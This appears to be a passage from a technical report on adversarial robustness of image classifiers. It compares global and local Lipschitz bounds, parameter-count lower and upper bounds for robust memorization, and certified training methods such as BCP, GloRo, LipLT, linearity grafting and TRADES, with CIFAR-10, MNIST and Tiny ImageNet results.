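If σ² = 0.25, Lr = 0.2 and the function fits the training data perfectly, the gap is at least 0.21. A smooth function that memorizes noise therefore looks far more robust on its training set than it is on new data.

The group recover the bound of order n^(1/d) from this gap. They get a different bound, which depends on r, when they consider only functions with a small robust loss. They call this the local setting, where "local" refers to a subset of functions rather than a neighbourhood of an input. This bound is hard to use for images because it requires γ to exceed a multiple of n^(−1/d), and n^(−1/d) is 0.996 for CIFAR-10. More and colleagues note that the number of parameters does not appear directly in the bound, so the bound cannot show whether global smoothness needs a larger network.

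*The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a version of the law for classifiers, in which a model needs on the order of nd parameters to have both low training error and predictions that are confident relative to the Lipschitz constant of its scores. Peter describes a related result from the same work that replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. If a classifier fits n samples and comes from a finite family of e^p classifiers, with p at least n, this distance is at most of order p/(n√d). Under this bound, doubling the average distance requires at least twice the p, whereas halving the Lipschitz constant in the original law requires four times the p. The average distance is closer to what a local constraint is meant to achieve, but it too can be large even when a few inputs lie very close to the boundary.

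### Parameters for robustness around the training points

The local results concern robust memorization, which requires a network to fit every training point and give the same output throughout a ball around it. The radius of the ball is the robustness ratio ρ times half the separation. Since the output is constant on each ball, the network's local Lipschitz constant there is zero, but between the balls its slope can be arbitrarily large.

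*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) bounds the number of parameters that ReLU networks need for this at every ρ between 0 and 1. The network size must work for every dataset of n distinct points. The following sizes are sufficient, ignoring constants, logarithms and the d parameters that connect a neuron to the input.

| Robustness ratio ρ | Sufficient number of parameters |
|---|---|
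| up to 1/(5n√d) | √n |
| from 1/(5n√d) to 1/(5√d) | n · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2) |
| above 1/(5√d) | n · d² · ρ⁴ |

In the middle range the network may mislabel an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball.

For the smallest ratios, robustness requires no more parameters than ordinary memorization, which needs about √n, or about 224 for 50,000 images. There are 2^50,000 ways to label them in two classes, so each of the 224 parameters would have to store about 224 bits, far more precision than real networks use.

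For CIFAR-10's dimensions, the first range ends at ρ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸ and the second at ρ ≈ 0.0036. The usual certified radius corresponds to a ratio of about 0.06, based on the distances Huster's group measured and excluding the closest 5% of images. This is above both ranges, so only the last row of the table matters in practice.

The construction for that row starts with a projection from d to m dimensions. It shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(m/d) but leaves the radius of each ball the same. The balls remain apart as long as ρ is at most (2/5)·√(m/d), so m has to be proportional to ρ²d. A network whose width is proportional to m then memorizes the projected balls. It uses about m² parameters per training point, so the total is about n · m², which is of order n · d² · ρ⁴.

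### A lower bound from the width of the first layer

Kim and colleagues also prove that some datasets require many parameters. The total is at least of order

(ρ² · min(n, d) + 1) · d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d) · √n.

The term with d comes from the first hidden layer. Suppose one class contains the origin and the other contains the d unit vectors along the coordinate axes. The origin is at distance 1 from each unit vector, so the ball around each point has radius ρ/2.

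Let W be the weight matrix of the first layer, with m rows, one for each neuron. The network's output depends on x only through Wx. If an input near the origin and an input near some unit vector give the same Wx, the network gives them the same output and fails. The difference between two such inputs can be any vector within distance ρ of that unit vector. So every unit vector must lie at least ρ from the null space of W, the set of vectors that W sends to zero.

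The null space has at least d − m dimensions, and the squared distances from the d unit vectors to a subspace of exactly d − m dimensions add up to m. At least one unit vector is therefore within √(m/d) of the null space, so ρ ≤ √(m/d), or m ≥ ρ²d. At ρ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the first layer needs at least 31 neurons. If the layer is fully connected, 31 neurons have 95,263 parameters, including one bias each.

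The √n term becomes important when ρ is close to 1. If two training points with opposite labels lie at s and −s, where s has k coordinates, each +1 or −1, then they are 2√k apart. The unit vector along the j-th axis is at distance √(k − 1) from whichever point has +1 in that coordinate. When ρ = √((k − 1)/k), the balls around the two points therefore reach all k unit vectors, and the signs in s determine their labels. Robustly memorizing just two points can thus require any combination of k labels, and the network needs enough capacity to produce every combination.

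### Robustness on unseen data

Li and colleagues had earlier found that about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for robustness at the training points when ρ is below 1/2. Their ReLU network contains a small subnetwork for each training point in the positive class. Each subnetwork approximates the squared distance to its point and outputs a high value near it and a very low one farther away. The sum of these subnetworks is nearly the same function as Bubeck and Sellke's sum of bumps, although Bubeck and Sellke wanted a small global Lipschitz constant rather than robustness near the training points.

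Robustness on new data can require far more parameters. Li and colleagues proved that a ReLU network may need exponentially many in the input dimension d, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly. They build a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates and place one data point at each grid position. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below 1/2 for the other, so the flat boundary at 1/2 separates them. If the robustness radius is larger than this offset, the ball around each data point includes the point at the same grid position whose last coordinate is 1/2. A robust network must then fit an arbitrary labeling of the grid positions, and the number of positions is exponential in d.

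If the data lie on a k-dimensional curved surface inside the d-dimensional space, the number of parameters needed still grows exponentially, but in k instead of d. The exponent of the upper bound also includes a factor of log d. Earlier estimates of k for handwritten digits are near 10.

These lower bounds apply to any robust classifier, however steep it is away from the data, so they don't show that global smoothness needs more parameters than local robustness. They are also worst-case bounds, because the grid has arbitrary labels at exponentially many positions and the test distribution gives weight to all of them. Photographs probably have much more regular labels, since networks of ordinary size recognize new ones well.

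### Both costs on one scale

None of these papers compares the two kinds of smoothness at the same robustness radius. The comparison here is this report's own calculation.

Take random points on the unit sphere. They lie about √2 apart, so half the separation is about 0.7 and the radius at ratio ρ is about 0.7ρ. Suppose a global constant certifies every training point at that radius. Dividing the scores by the smallest margin and clipping them at −1 and 1 gives a function that fits the labels exactly, with a Lipschitz constant of at most about 1.4/ρ. The law of robustness then applies with L of order 1/ρ, and it requires

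p ≥ nd/L² ≈ ndρ²

parameters, leaving out constants and logarithms. With n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the bounds are as follows.

| ρ | Lower bound for a global constant (ndρ²) | Lower bound for local robustness | Sufficient for local robustness (nd²ρ⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 138,000 | 12,000 | 382,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 million | 98,000 | 47 million |
| 0.3 | 13.8 million | 853,000 | 3.8 billion |

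Proving that global smoothness requires more parameters than local robustness would take a lower bound for the global constant that exceeds the number of parameters sufficient for local robustness on the same data. The table shows no such case. At ρ = 0.1, the global bound of about 1.5 million lies between the local lower bound of about 100,000 and the local upper bound of about 47 million. At ρ = 0.3, the construction of Li and colleagues needs about 154 million nonzero weights, which is far fewer than 3.8 billion but still eleven times the global bound. For ratios below 0.03, the global bound never exceeds the local upper bound by more than a constant factor.

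The factor of 31 between 1.5 million and 47 million doesn't come from smoothness either. Both constructions project the data onto about ρ²d ≈ 31 dimensions. The sum of bumps then stores 31 numbers per training point, while the ReLU construction uses on the order of 31 × 31 weights per point.

One can go further and adapt the proof of the law to local robustness. (This argument, too, is this report's own.) Fix a network and a radius r. Let A be the set of inputs around which the network gives the positive label throughout the ball of radius r, and let B be the same set for the negative label. Any point of A is at least 2r from any point of B, because otherwise their balls would overlap. The function

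h(x) = clip(dist(x, B)/r − 1, −1, 1)

therefore equals 1 on A and −1 on B, and its global Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r. This is the familiar distance function again. By isoperimetry, A or B must have probability at most about exp(−dr²), so the network robustly fits n random labels with probability at most about exp(−ndr²). The union bound then requires a family of networks whose number has a logarithm of at least about ndr².

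If each of p parameters has b bits, there are at most 2^(pb) networks, so pb must be at least of order ndρ². This is the law's requirement for a global constant, but the argument requires robustness only around the training points, and the network may be arbitrarily steep elsewhere. On random data, the sum of bumps achieves a global constant of order 1/ρ with about ndρ² stored numbers. If functions of that form are allowed, global smoothness on such data therefore needs at most b times as many parameters as robustness around the training points, up to constants and logarithms. This does not establish whether ReLU networks can do the same.

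Bubeck and Sellke mention an earlier theorem by Gao and colleagues that also gives a requirement of order nd. That theorem is about robust interpolation of arbitrary labels on well-separated points instead of the Lipschitz constant, and its requirement is on the VC dimension (the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way).

### Constants, depth and real images

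The bounds in the table apply to different data. The law holds for typical samples from a distribution with noisy labels, while Kim and colleagues' lower bound needs one specially built dataset and their upper bound covers every dataset. A particular set of photographs could be much easier to fit than either the typical noisy samples or the specially built dataset. The theorems also don't rule out that a small network could be locally robust on those photographs while no globally smooth network of the same size fits them.

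The omitted constants change these estimates by large factors. Peter proves the law with an explicit factor of γ/2⁹ in front of the square root, which he did not try to optimize. With γ = 1, c = 1 and L = 10, this reduces the requirement from 1.5 million parameters to fewer than six. The local upper bound increases instead, because the condition ρ ≤ (2/5)·√(m/d) requires a projection onto about 192 dimensions rather than 31. This alone multiplies the 47 million by about 39. Only the minimum of 31 neurons in the first layer has no hidden constant.

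Depth also weakens the law. For a network with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke's general bound is of order √(nd/(Dp)). Kim and colleagues' construction at large ρ has on the order of n layers, and at that depth the bound is almost vacuous. But if the network's product bound stays below B, log B replaces the factor D. Certified training keeps the product bound small, so depth barely weakens the law for networks trained that way.

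Kim and colleagues count every entry of a weight matrix, including zeros, whereas Li and colleagues count only nonzero weights. The law can be stated with each shared weight counted once. It can also be stated with only nonzero weights counted, though this weakens it by a logarithmic factor. Counting shared weights once matters for convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image. A convolutional layer with 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels has 896 parameters but produces 32,768 outputs on a CIFAR-10 image, so it exceeds the minimum width of 31 with far fewer than 95,263 parameters.

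For real images, d itself is uncertain, since photographs probably occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, using an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The law then predicts that a robust fit needs between one and ten million parameters. They compare this with experiments in which robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. They call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments used test images instead of training images and measured robustness to changes in single pixel values instead of Euclidean distance.

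## Whether training with certified local bounds recovers accuracy

The parameter counts do not show whether a network of fixed size does better under a local bound than under a global one. Huang and colleagues compared the two in training experiments in 2021. Their local bound improved accuracy, but the two bounds differed in more than the region they covered.

### A ball and a box

Certified training needs a bound for every image in every batch, and the bound must be differentiable so that gradient descent can use it. Semidefinite and mixed-integer programs are too slow for this, so researchers had mostly applied them to small networks after training.

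In *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (2020), Lee, Lee and Park considered local Lipschitz constants infeasible in the training loop for medium-sized networks. Their compromise, box constraint propagation (BCP), follows two regions through the network. The first is a ball whose radius at layer k is the maximum input change ε times the product of the first k spectral norms, which is the usual global bound. The second is a box, which gives each neuron a range of possible values. The half-width of that range is the sum of the half-widths of the neuron's inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The ball also limits each neuron's range, and BCP keeps whichever limit is tighter.

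At the last hidden layer, the true values must lie in both the ball and the box. BCP searches this overlap for the worst point, where the correct class has the smallest lead over a rival. It starts at the worst point of the ball, moves every coordinate outside the box back to the box's edge, and stretches the other coordinates until the point is on the ball's surface again. Repeating these steps finds the worst point of the overlap in fewer rounds than the layer has neurons.

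BCP is partly global and partly local, because the ball has the same radius for every image but the box depends on the image. On trained networks, adding the box reduced the worst-case movement of the scores by an average of 55.4% on MNIST, 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

Lee and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 network had six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 2.25 million parameters. At radius 36/255, BCP certified 51.3% of test images, compared with 38.1% for Lipschitz-margin training, which uses the ball alone. The box probably explains only part of this difference, because GloRo, which doesn't use a box either, certified 49.3% with ReLU on the same architecture. So the loss and the training schedule must matter a good deal.

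### Deleting the neurons that stay constant

Huang's group compute ranges in the same way as BCP but use them to shrink the weight matrices. For each image, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Bound the range of every neuron's input while the image moves within the ball of radius ε.
2. Find the neurons whose output cannot change. A ReLU whose input never rises above zero, for example, always gives zero.
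3. Delete the row that feeds each of these neurons from the weight matrix before it, and the column that reads its output from the matrix after it.
4. Compute the spectral norms of the reduced matrices and multiply them.

The product is a valid Lipschitz bound on the ball because a constant neuron passes no change to the next layer. It never exceeds the global product bound, since deleting a row or column cannot increase a spectral norm. But it may be barely smaller if the deleted rows and columns contribute little to the direction that the matrix stretches most. The group used this bound in place of the global one in both GloRo's training loss and BCP's.

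An ordinary ReLU is constant only for negative inputs. To create more constant neurons, the group gave each ReLU a learnable upper limit θ, so its output is also constant when its whole input range lies above θ. MaxMin has no constant region, so the group capped the larger of its two outputs at one learnable threshold and kept the smaller from falling below another.

A ReLU whose input stays positive is linear on the ball, but using this linearity does not always tighten the bound. For a network with three weight matrices, the group separated the linear neurons from the varying ones and derived a bound that is a sum of four terms. One term multiplies the matrices together before taking the norm, so it can be far below the product bound, but the sum of all four can exceed the product bound. Deleting constant neurons never raises the bound above the product bound.

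They also designed a sparsity loss to push neurons into their constant regions. For a ReLU whose input ranges from LB to UB, it is

max(0, UB) + max(0, θ − LB).

The first term falls to zero when the whole range is negative, and the second when the whole range is above θ. The second term worked better at a tenth of the first term's weight. On Tiny ImageNet, the sparsity loss raised a ReLU network's certified accuracy slightly, from 19.9% to 20.7%, but at ten times the best weight the accuracy was 19.8%. The group set the loss's weight to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it did not contribute to the gains there.

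### A network small enough to check by hand

The paper illustrates the method with a network that has three inputs and two hidden layers. Both hidden layers have the weight matrix diag(3, 2, 1), the output weights are (1, 1, 1), and every ReLU has an upper limit of 1. The spectral norms are 3, 3 and √3, so the global product bound is 9√3, or about 15.6.

Now take the input (1, −1, 0) and a radius of 0.1.

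| Neuron | Input to first ReLU | Output | Input to second ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −2.2 to −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

In each layer, only the third neuron varies. After the deletions, each matrix has a single entry of 1 left, so the local bound is 1 · 1 · 1 = 1. This is also the true local constant, because the network's output on this ball is 1 + max(x₃, 0). With ordinary ReLUs, the first neuron would also vary and the local bound would be 9√2, or about 12.7. The upper limits therefore account for most of the improvement.

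The bound fell from 15.6 to 1 partly because the global bound was loose and partly because the local bound covers only the ball. The network is steepest where all three inputs are small and positive, with slopes of 9, 4 and 1 along the three axes, so its true global constant is √98, or about 9.9. Looseness therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.6, and the restriction to the ball accounts for the other factor of 9.9. Trained networks gain much less from this restriction.

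### Results from 2021

The table shows results for the CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, at radius 36/255. With ordinary training, the network reached 87.5% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy.

| Training loss | Bound | Activation | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | global | ReLU | 70.7% | 49.3% |
| GloRo | local | clipped ReLU | 76.4% | 51.3% |
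| BCP | global ball, local box | ReLU | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| BCP | local | clipped ReLU | 70.7% | 54.3% |
| GloRo | global | MaxMin | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| BCP | local | clipped MaxMin | 77.4% | 60.7% |

With ReLU, the local bound recovered part of the clean accuracy lost relative to ordinary training. It regained 5.0 of the 21.8 percentage points lost with BCP and 5.7 of the 16.8 lost with GloRo. Certified accuracy rose by only 2 or 3 points.

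Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised certified accuracy more than switching to the local bound did. It added 9.1 points for GloRo, with the global bound unchanged, and 6.4 points for the local method. Once both methods used MaxMin, the local bound added 2.3 points of certified accuracy and 0.4 points of clean accuracy. Another global method, which uses MaxMin and orthogonal convolutions, had already certified 59.2%, only 1.5 points less than the local method.

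MaxMin also left less accuracy to recover. Adversarial training, which puts no Lipschitz bound in the loss, reached 80.7% clean accuracy on the same architecture, only 3.7 points above GloRo with MaxMin.

On MNIST, at a radius of 1.58, the local bound raised GloRo's clean accuracy from 92.9% to 96.3% and its certified accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8%, the paper's largest gain in certified accuracy. With BCP's loss, certified accuracy rose only from 47.9% to 48.7%.

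On Tiny ImageNet, the local bound with GloRo's loss and ReLU raised clean accuracy from 31.3% to 37.4%, but certified accuracy stayed at 13.2%. The clean gain is hard to interpret because the local network had ten layers and the GloRo network had eight. With BCP's loss and the same architecture for both methods, the local bound raised clean accuracy from 28.7% to 30.8% and certified accuracy from 20.0% to 20.7%. With MaxMin activations, certified accuracy was 22.4% for GloRo and 23.4% for the local method.

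Some of these gains may be overstated. Huang's group reported the best of three runs for their own method, with a certified accuracy of 54.3%, while the mean was 54.0%. Leino and colleagues had reported higher certified accuracies for GloRo with ReLU than those in Huang's comparison. Compared with those higher figures, the local bound with GloRo's loss was 0.3 points better on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 points worse on Tiny ImageNet. None of the comparisons included a model trained with clipped activations under the global bound, so part of the improvement could come from the clipping rather than the local bound.

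### Why the bound has to be in the training loss

Huang's group also applied their local bound to a CIFAR-10 network already trained with BCP. This raised certified accuracy from 51.3% to 51.8%, whereas training with the local bound gave 54.3%.

The gain was small because the average local bound of BCP's trained network, 11.08, was only slightly below its global bound of 11.35. This fits Leino and colleagues' argument that training under a global bound evens out a network's slopes. It also means we can't judge local training by computing local bounds for globally trained networks, since a network trained with local bounds from the start might be quite different.

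In Huang's experiments, the network trained with the local method ended with an average local bound of 6.68, only 15% below its global bound of 7.89. Early in training, the local method let the global bound rise higher than BCP did, which the group suggest gives the network more capacity. The final network also had more varying ReLUs than BCP's. The group infer that training switched off the rows and columns that contributed most to the bound and kept the others available for classification.

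The global bound alone certified 51.0% of test images for the locally trained network, almost the same as BCP's 51.3%, although the locally trained network's clean accuracy was 5 points higher. A network of this size can therefore have the higher clean accuracy and still be about as certifiable with a global bound. BCP's training failed to find such a network, or perhaps its unclipped ReLUs could not represent one. Using a local bound at test time added only 3.3 points of certified accuracy.

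### What the local bound costs

A global bound needs one power iteration per layer, and training can continue it from one batch to the next because the weights change slowly. The local method needs a separate power iteration for every image, since each image has its own reduced matrices. Continuing these from one pass through the data to the next requires storing a vector for each image and layer. For the CIFAR-10 network, this is about 114,000 numbers per image, or 5.7 billion for the whole training set. Huang's group notes that the vectors can be stored at low precision because they are only starting points.

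Random starting vectors avoid the storage but need more iterations. With two iterations per step from random starts, the network reached 76.7% clean accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy. Power iteration had stopped too early, so training treated the network as much smoother than it was. Ten iterations raised certified accuracy to 51.6%, still below the 54.3% reached with two iterations from stored vectors.

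One pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 69.8 seconds with the local bound, 26.0 with BCP and 6.5 with GloRo. An older method based on convex relaxation took 1,369 seconds. On Tiny ImageNet, the local bound took 398.8 seconds, only 16% longer than BCP's 343.5.

Certification needs accurate norms, and power iteration took an average of 137 iterations to converge for the second-last layer, but most images don't need this calculation. The global bound certifies 51.0% of the test images, and another 35.2% can't be certified because the network misclassifies them under attack. The local bound certifies about a quarter of the remaining 13.8%. Certifying the whole test set took about seven minutes. The group also ran a leading general-purpose verifier on a similar-sized network trained to be easy to verify, which took about 150 GPU hours and certified 51.1%.

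These certificates also depend on careful programming. Brau and colleagues describe a formal verification project that found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58 for a model that attacks could still fool within that radius. Local bounds increase the risk from power iteration, which must converge separately for each image. A newer method, Gram iteration, approaches the spectral norm from above, so stopping early makes the certificate too conservative instead of invalid.

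### Locality or a better calculation

Huang's local bound can be smaller than the global bound either because the function is flatter near the image than elsewhere or because the calculation is tighter on a small region. The absolute value function shows the second effect on its own. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1 both globally and near any point, but the product bound for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is 2. Near x = 1 the second neuron is always zero, and deleting it gives a local bound of 1, which halves the bound without giving the function any more freedom away from the data.

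One can get the same improvement with a tighter global bound. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, use the identity

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

For a network G · ReLU(Wx) with one hidden layer, the first part is linear and merges the two matrices. The second part has a slope of at most 1/2 in each neuron. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

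½‖GW‖ + ½‖G‖ · ‖W‖,

which never exceeds the product bound ‖G‖ · ‖W‖. For the absolute value function, GW is 0 and the bound is exactly 1, over the whole input space. In deeper networks, the method, called LipLT, applies this step at every layer. The number of norms to compute grows with the square of the depth, but running them in parallel on a GPU keeps the time roughly proportional to depth.

Their training loss penalizes steepness only along what they call vulnerable directions. These are directions in the space of scores, from the correct class towards its rivals. For a correctly classified image with label y, the certified radius is the smallest value, over all rivals i, of

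(score of y − score of i) / L_yi,

where L_yi bounds the global Lipschitz constant of that particular difference. The loss adds a penalty to cross-entropy that grows as this radius shrinks. It uses a smooth version of the minimum, which gives most weight to the rivals closest to overtaking the correct class. On the MNIST network, the average bound on a score difference was 2,760 with the product bound and the general factor √2. LipLT reduced it to 420, and bounding each difference directly reduced it to 64.

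On the CIFAR-10 architecture in the table above, with ReLU, this method reached 74.8% clean and 64.2% certified accuracy. Huang's local method had reached 70.7% clean and 54.3% certified accuracy with clipped ReLU, and 60.7% certified accuracy with MaxMin. On MNIST, the tighter global bound raised certified accuracy from 55.8% to 63.4% with the same clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the global method did worse than the local method with clipped ReLU, reaching 24.0% clean and 18.0% certified accuracy compared with 30.8% and 20.7%.

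Fazlyab's group changed the loss as well as the bound, so we can't credit the whole gain to the tighter bound. Still, even without a local bound, a ReLU network of this size can do much better on CIFAR-10 than Huang's. We therefore can't conclude from Huang's table that covering the whole input space was what limited the earlier methods. Fazlyab and colleagues do list their use of global constants as a limitation, and they hope to make the calculation local without much extra computation.

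A local bound can still work badly. Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks only a box of neuron ranges, without the ball that BCP also tracks. In Huang's comparison, IBP reached 33.0% clean and 23.4% certified accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 network, far worse than GloRo, which uses a global bound. The boxes grow quickly from layer to layer, so training has to restrict the weights severely to keep the boxes small.

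To isolate the effect of locality, an experiment would need the same loss and nearly exact local and global bounds. Using the same formula for both bounds is not enough, because a formula can be looser on a larger region, as the absolute value example shows.

### Replacing influential neurons with linear ones

Linearity grafting lowers local bounds by changing the network instead of the training loss. A verifier has to approximate any ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative, and the approximation errors accumulate through the layers. Replacing such a ReLU with a linear function avoids this approximation.

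The original 2022 version replaced ReLUs that were often unstable in this sense but had little effect on the output. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, replace influential ones instead. They start from an adversarially trained network and work backwards from the last layer, scoring each neuron by the width of its range times its largest weight into the next layer's selected neurons. They replace the highest-scoring unstable ReLUs with linear functions that have a trainable slope and offset, then continue adversarial training, optionally with a penalty that discourages instability in the remaining ReLUs.

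These certificates cover changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel, so the results are not comparable with the Euclidean ones above. The local Lipschitz constants also measure distance by the largest change in any pixel. The table gives results for a small CIFAR-10 network, with certified accuracy measured on 1,000 test images.

| Training | Local Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
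|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 65.95 | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| Certified, with IBP | 20.82 | 61.5% | 49.5% |
| Grafting with the extra penalty | 16.63 | 71.1% | 52.0% |

Grafting gave a lower local Lipschitz constant and better accuracy than IBP. More recent certified training methods reached 57.0% and 58.3% certified accuracy with about 71% clean accuracy, but took more than 180 minutes to train. Grafting without the extra penalty reached 51.6% certified accuracy in 39 minutes. On MNIST, the new version had lower certified accuracy than the original, 81.8% against 95.3%, when each used its own stabilizing penalty.

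Choosing influential neurons to graft seems to matter little. When Han and Kim grafted the lowest-scoring neurons instead, the local constant was 17.49 and certified accuracy was 51.7%, a difference of three images in the sample from grafting the influential ones. Their claim that grafting never increases the local constant is false as stated. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, which has slope 1, but replacing both ReLUs with the identity gives x − (−x) = 2x, which has slope 2. The claim may hold for bounds that add up each neuron's contribution separately, which would be enough to help a verifier.

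Grafting lowered clean accuracy by 9 points compared with adversarial training, even though its loss included no global bound. Making a network smoother near the data can therefore lower accuracy substantially too, at least when it means giving up nonlinear neurons.

### Use since 2021

Huang's group believed they were the first to use a certified local Lipschitz bound in training for robustness, and few researchers seem to have followed them. Brau and colleagues describe networks built entirely from layers with Lipschitz constant 1 as by far the most common design, and these networks have a global bound. Xu and Sivaranjani compute local bounds, but for already trained networks. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a tighter semidefinite bound in training, but the bound is global. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz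 Training* (2026) trains for local smoothness by penalizing steep changes between each image and a sampled neighbour, but does not guarantee it.

The small gain over MaxMin and the extra computation probably explain much of this. Local information is more common in training against changes to individual pixel values, where IBP and its successors compute ranges around each training image. These methods bound the network's outputs directly, without a Lipschitz constant.

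Local Lipschitz bounds may matter more for transformers. Standard attention layers multiply the input by itself, so their slope can grow without limit as the input grows. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that these layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant but do have a finite one on every ball, so only a global certificate requires a different kind of attention. However, the known local bounds grow with the length of the input sequence, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

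## Whether smoothness trained near the data without a certificate is enough

A certified local bound has to hold in every direction around an image, which makes it slow to compute and often loose. Some training schemes skip the bound and instead penalize the difference between the network's output at a training image and its output at one nearby point. This loss does not limit how steep the network can be far from the data. If global bounds were the main reason robust networks lose accuracy, networks trained this way should keep most of their accuracy.

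### TRADES and its search for the worst neighbour

The best-known scheme of this kind is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts: inputs it already misclassifies, and inputs it classifies correctly but that lie within the robustness radius ε of the decision boundary. The loss has one term for each:

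cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)), over all x′ within ε of x.

Here f(x) is the list of predicted probabilities, and β sets the weight of the second term. KL measures the difference between two sets of predictions. GloRo's loss also uses KL, but it computes the second set from a global Lipschitz bound, while TRADES takes it from a neighbouring input.

Finding the true maximum is too hard, so TRADES searches for a bad neighbour of each image:

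1. Start at the image plus a tiny amount of random noise. At the image itself the difference is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction to follow.
2. Compute the gradient of the difference with respect to x′, and move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that increases it. For CIFAR-10 the step is 0.007.
3. If any pixel value is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to that limit. For CIFAR-10, ε is 0.031.
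4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then update the weights to reduce both terms of the loss at the point found.

Each repetition needs another forward and backward pass through the network, and Zhang's group estimated that adversarial training generally takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Researchers still use TRADES in much the same form. *SORA* (2026), for example, uses it as a baseline with ten search steps and β = 6.

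### What the penalty limits

Suppose the search did find the true maximum, D. By Pinsker's inequality, no class probability can then change by more than √(D/2) anywhere in the ball. If D is 0.02, this limit is 0.1, so a class with probability 0.9 at the training image keeps at least 0.8 throughout the ball, and the label cannot change. Between the image and the edge of the ball, the average slope of any class probability is then at most 0.1/ε. This is why Yang and colleagues describe TRADES as a soft smoothness constraint in a small ball around each training image.

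The penalty differs from a limit on the local Lipschitz constant in two ways. It limits the total change across the ball, so the output could still rise steeply over a short distance. It also acts on probabilities instead of scores. If the correct class's score leads its only rival's by 20 and the lead falls to 10 at a neighbouring point, the penalty is only about 0.00005. TRADES therefore lets the scores change steeply where the margin is large, which does not harm robustness.

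The guarantee holds only if D is the true maximum. A search may miss the worst point and give a value for D that is too low.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising the weight β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. They illustrate the conflict between the two with a line on which the label alternates every ε. The classifier with the best clean accuracy makes no errors on this line, but an attack can change its answer at every point. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The classes touch in this example, but in real image datasets they lie apart.

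### Comparing training methods

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* compares TRADES with other training methods on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet and a small synthetic regression task. To estimate local smoothness, Yang's group searched around each test image for the point x′ that maximizes

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞,

the sum of the changes in all outputs divided by the largest change in any pixel. They took ten gradient steps and averaged the results over the test images. These estimates use different distances from the Euclidean constants reported earlier, so the two cannot be compared.

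The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.031. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like the TRADES search but is designed to increase the classification loss. Each gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points. Robust self-training, used here with only labelled images, adds the loss on clean images to the loss on attacked ones.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Estimated local constant | Clean gap | Gap under attack |
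|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| Local linearity penalty | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Robust self-training, weight 0.5 | 85.1% | 39.6% | 20.7 | 14.8 | 36.3 |
| Robust self-training, weight 2 | 83.9% | 41.8% | 23.8 | 15.9 | 43.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 | 16.3 | 49.9 |
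| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 | 14.8 | 44.6 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 22.4 | 14.2 | 47.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 | 14.5 | 42.7 |

TRADES with β = 6 produced the smoothest and most robust network, but the local Lipschitz constant alone is a poor predictor of robustness. The networks trained with the gradient penalty and with TRADES at β = 1 have almost the same constant, yet the TRADES network is twice as accurate under attack. The constant doesn't account for the margin, and when the margin is small, a small perturbation can change even a smooth network's prediction.

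Even the best of these networks lost about 9 points of clean accuracy, although its training loss included no global Lipschitz bound. The drop was smaller on Restricted ImageNet, where the attack radius is only 0.005. TRADES with β = 3 reached 90.8% clean accuracy and 82.3% under attack, compared with 93.5% clean accuracy for ordinary training.

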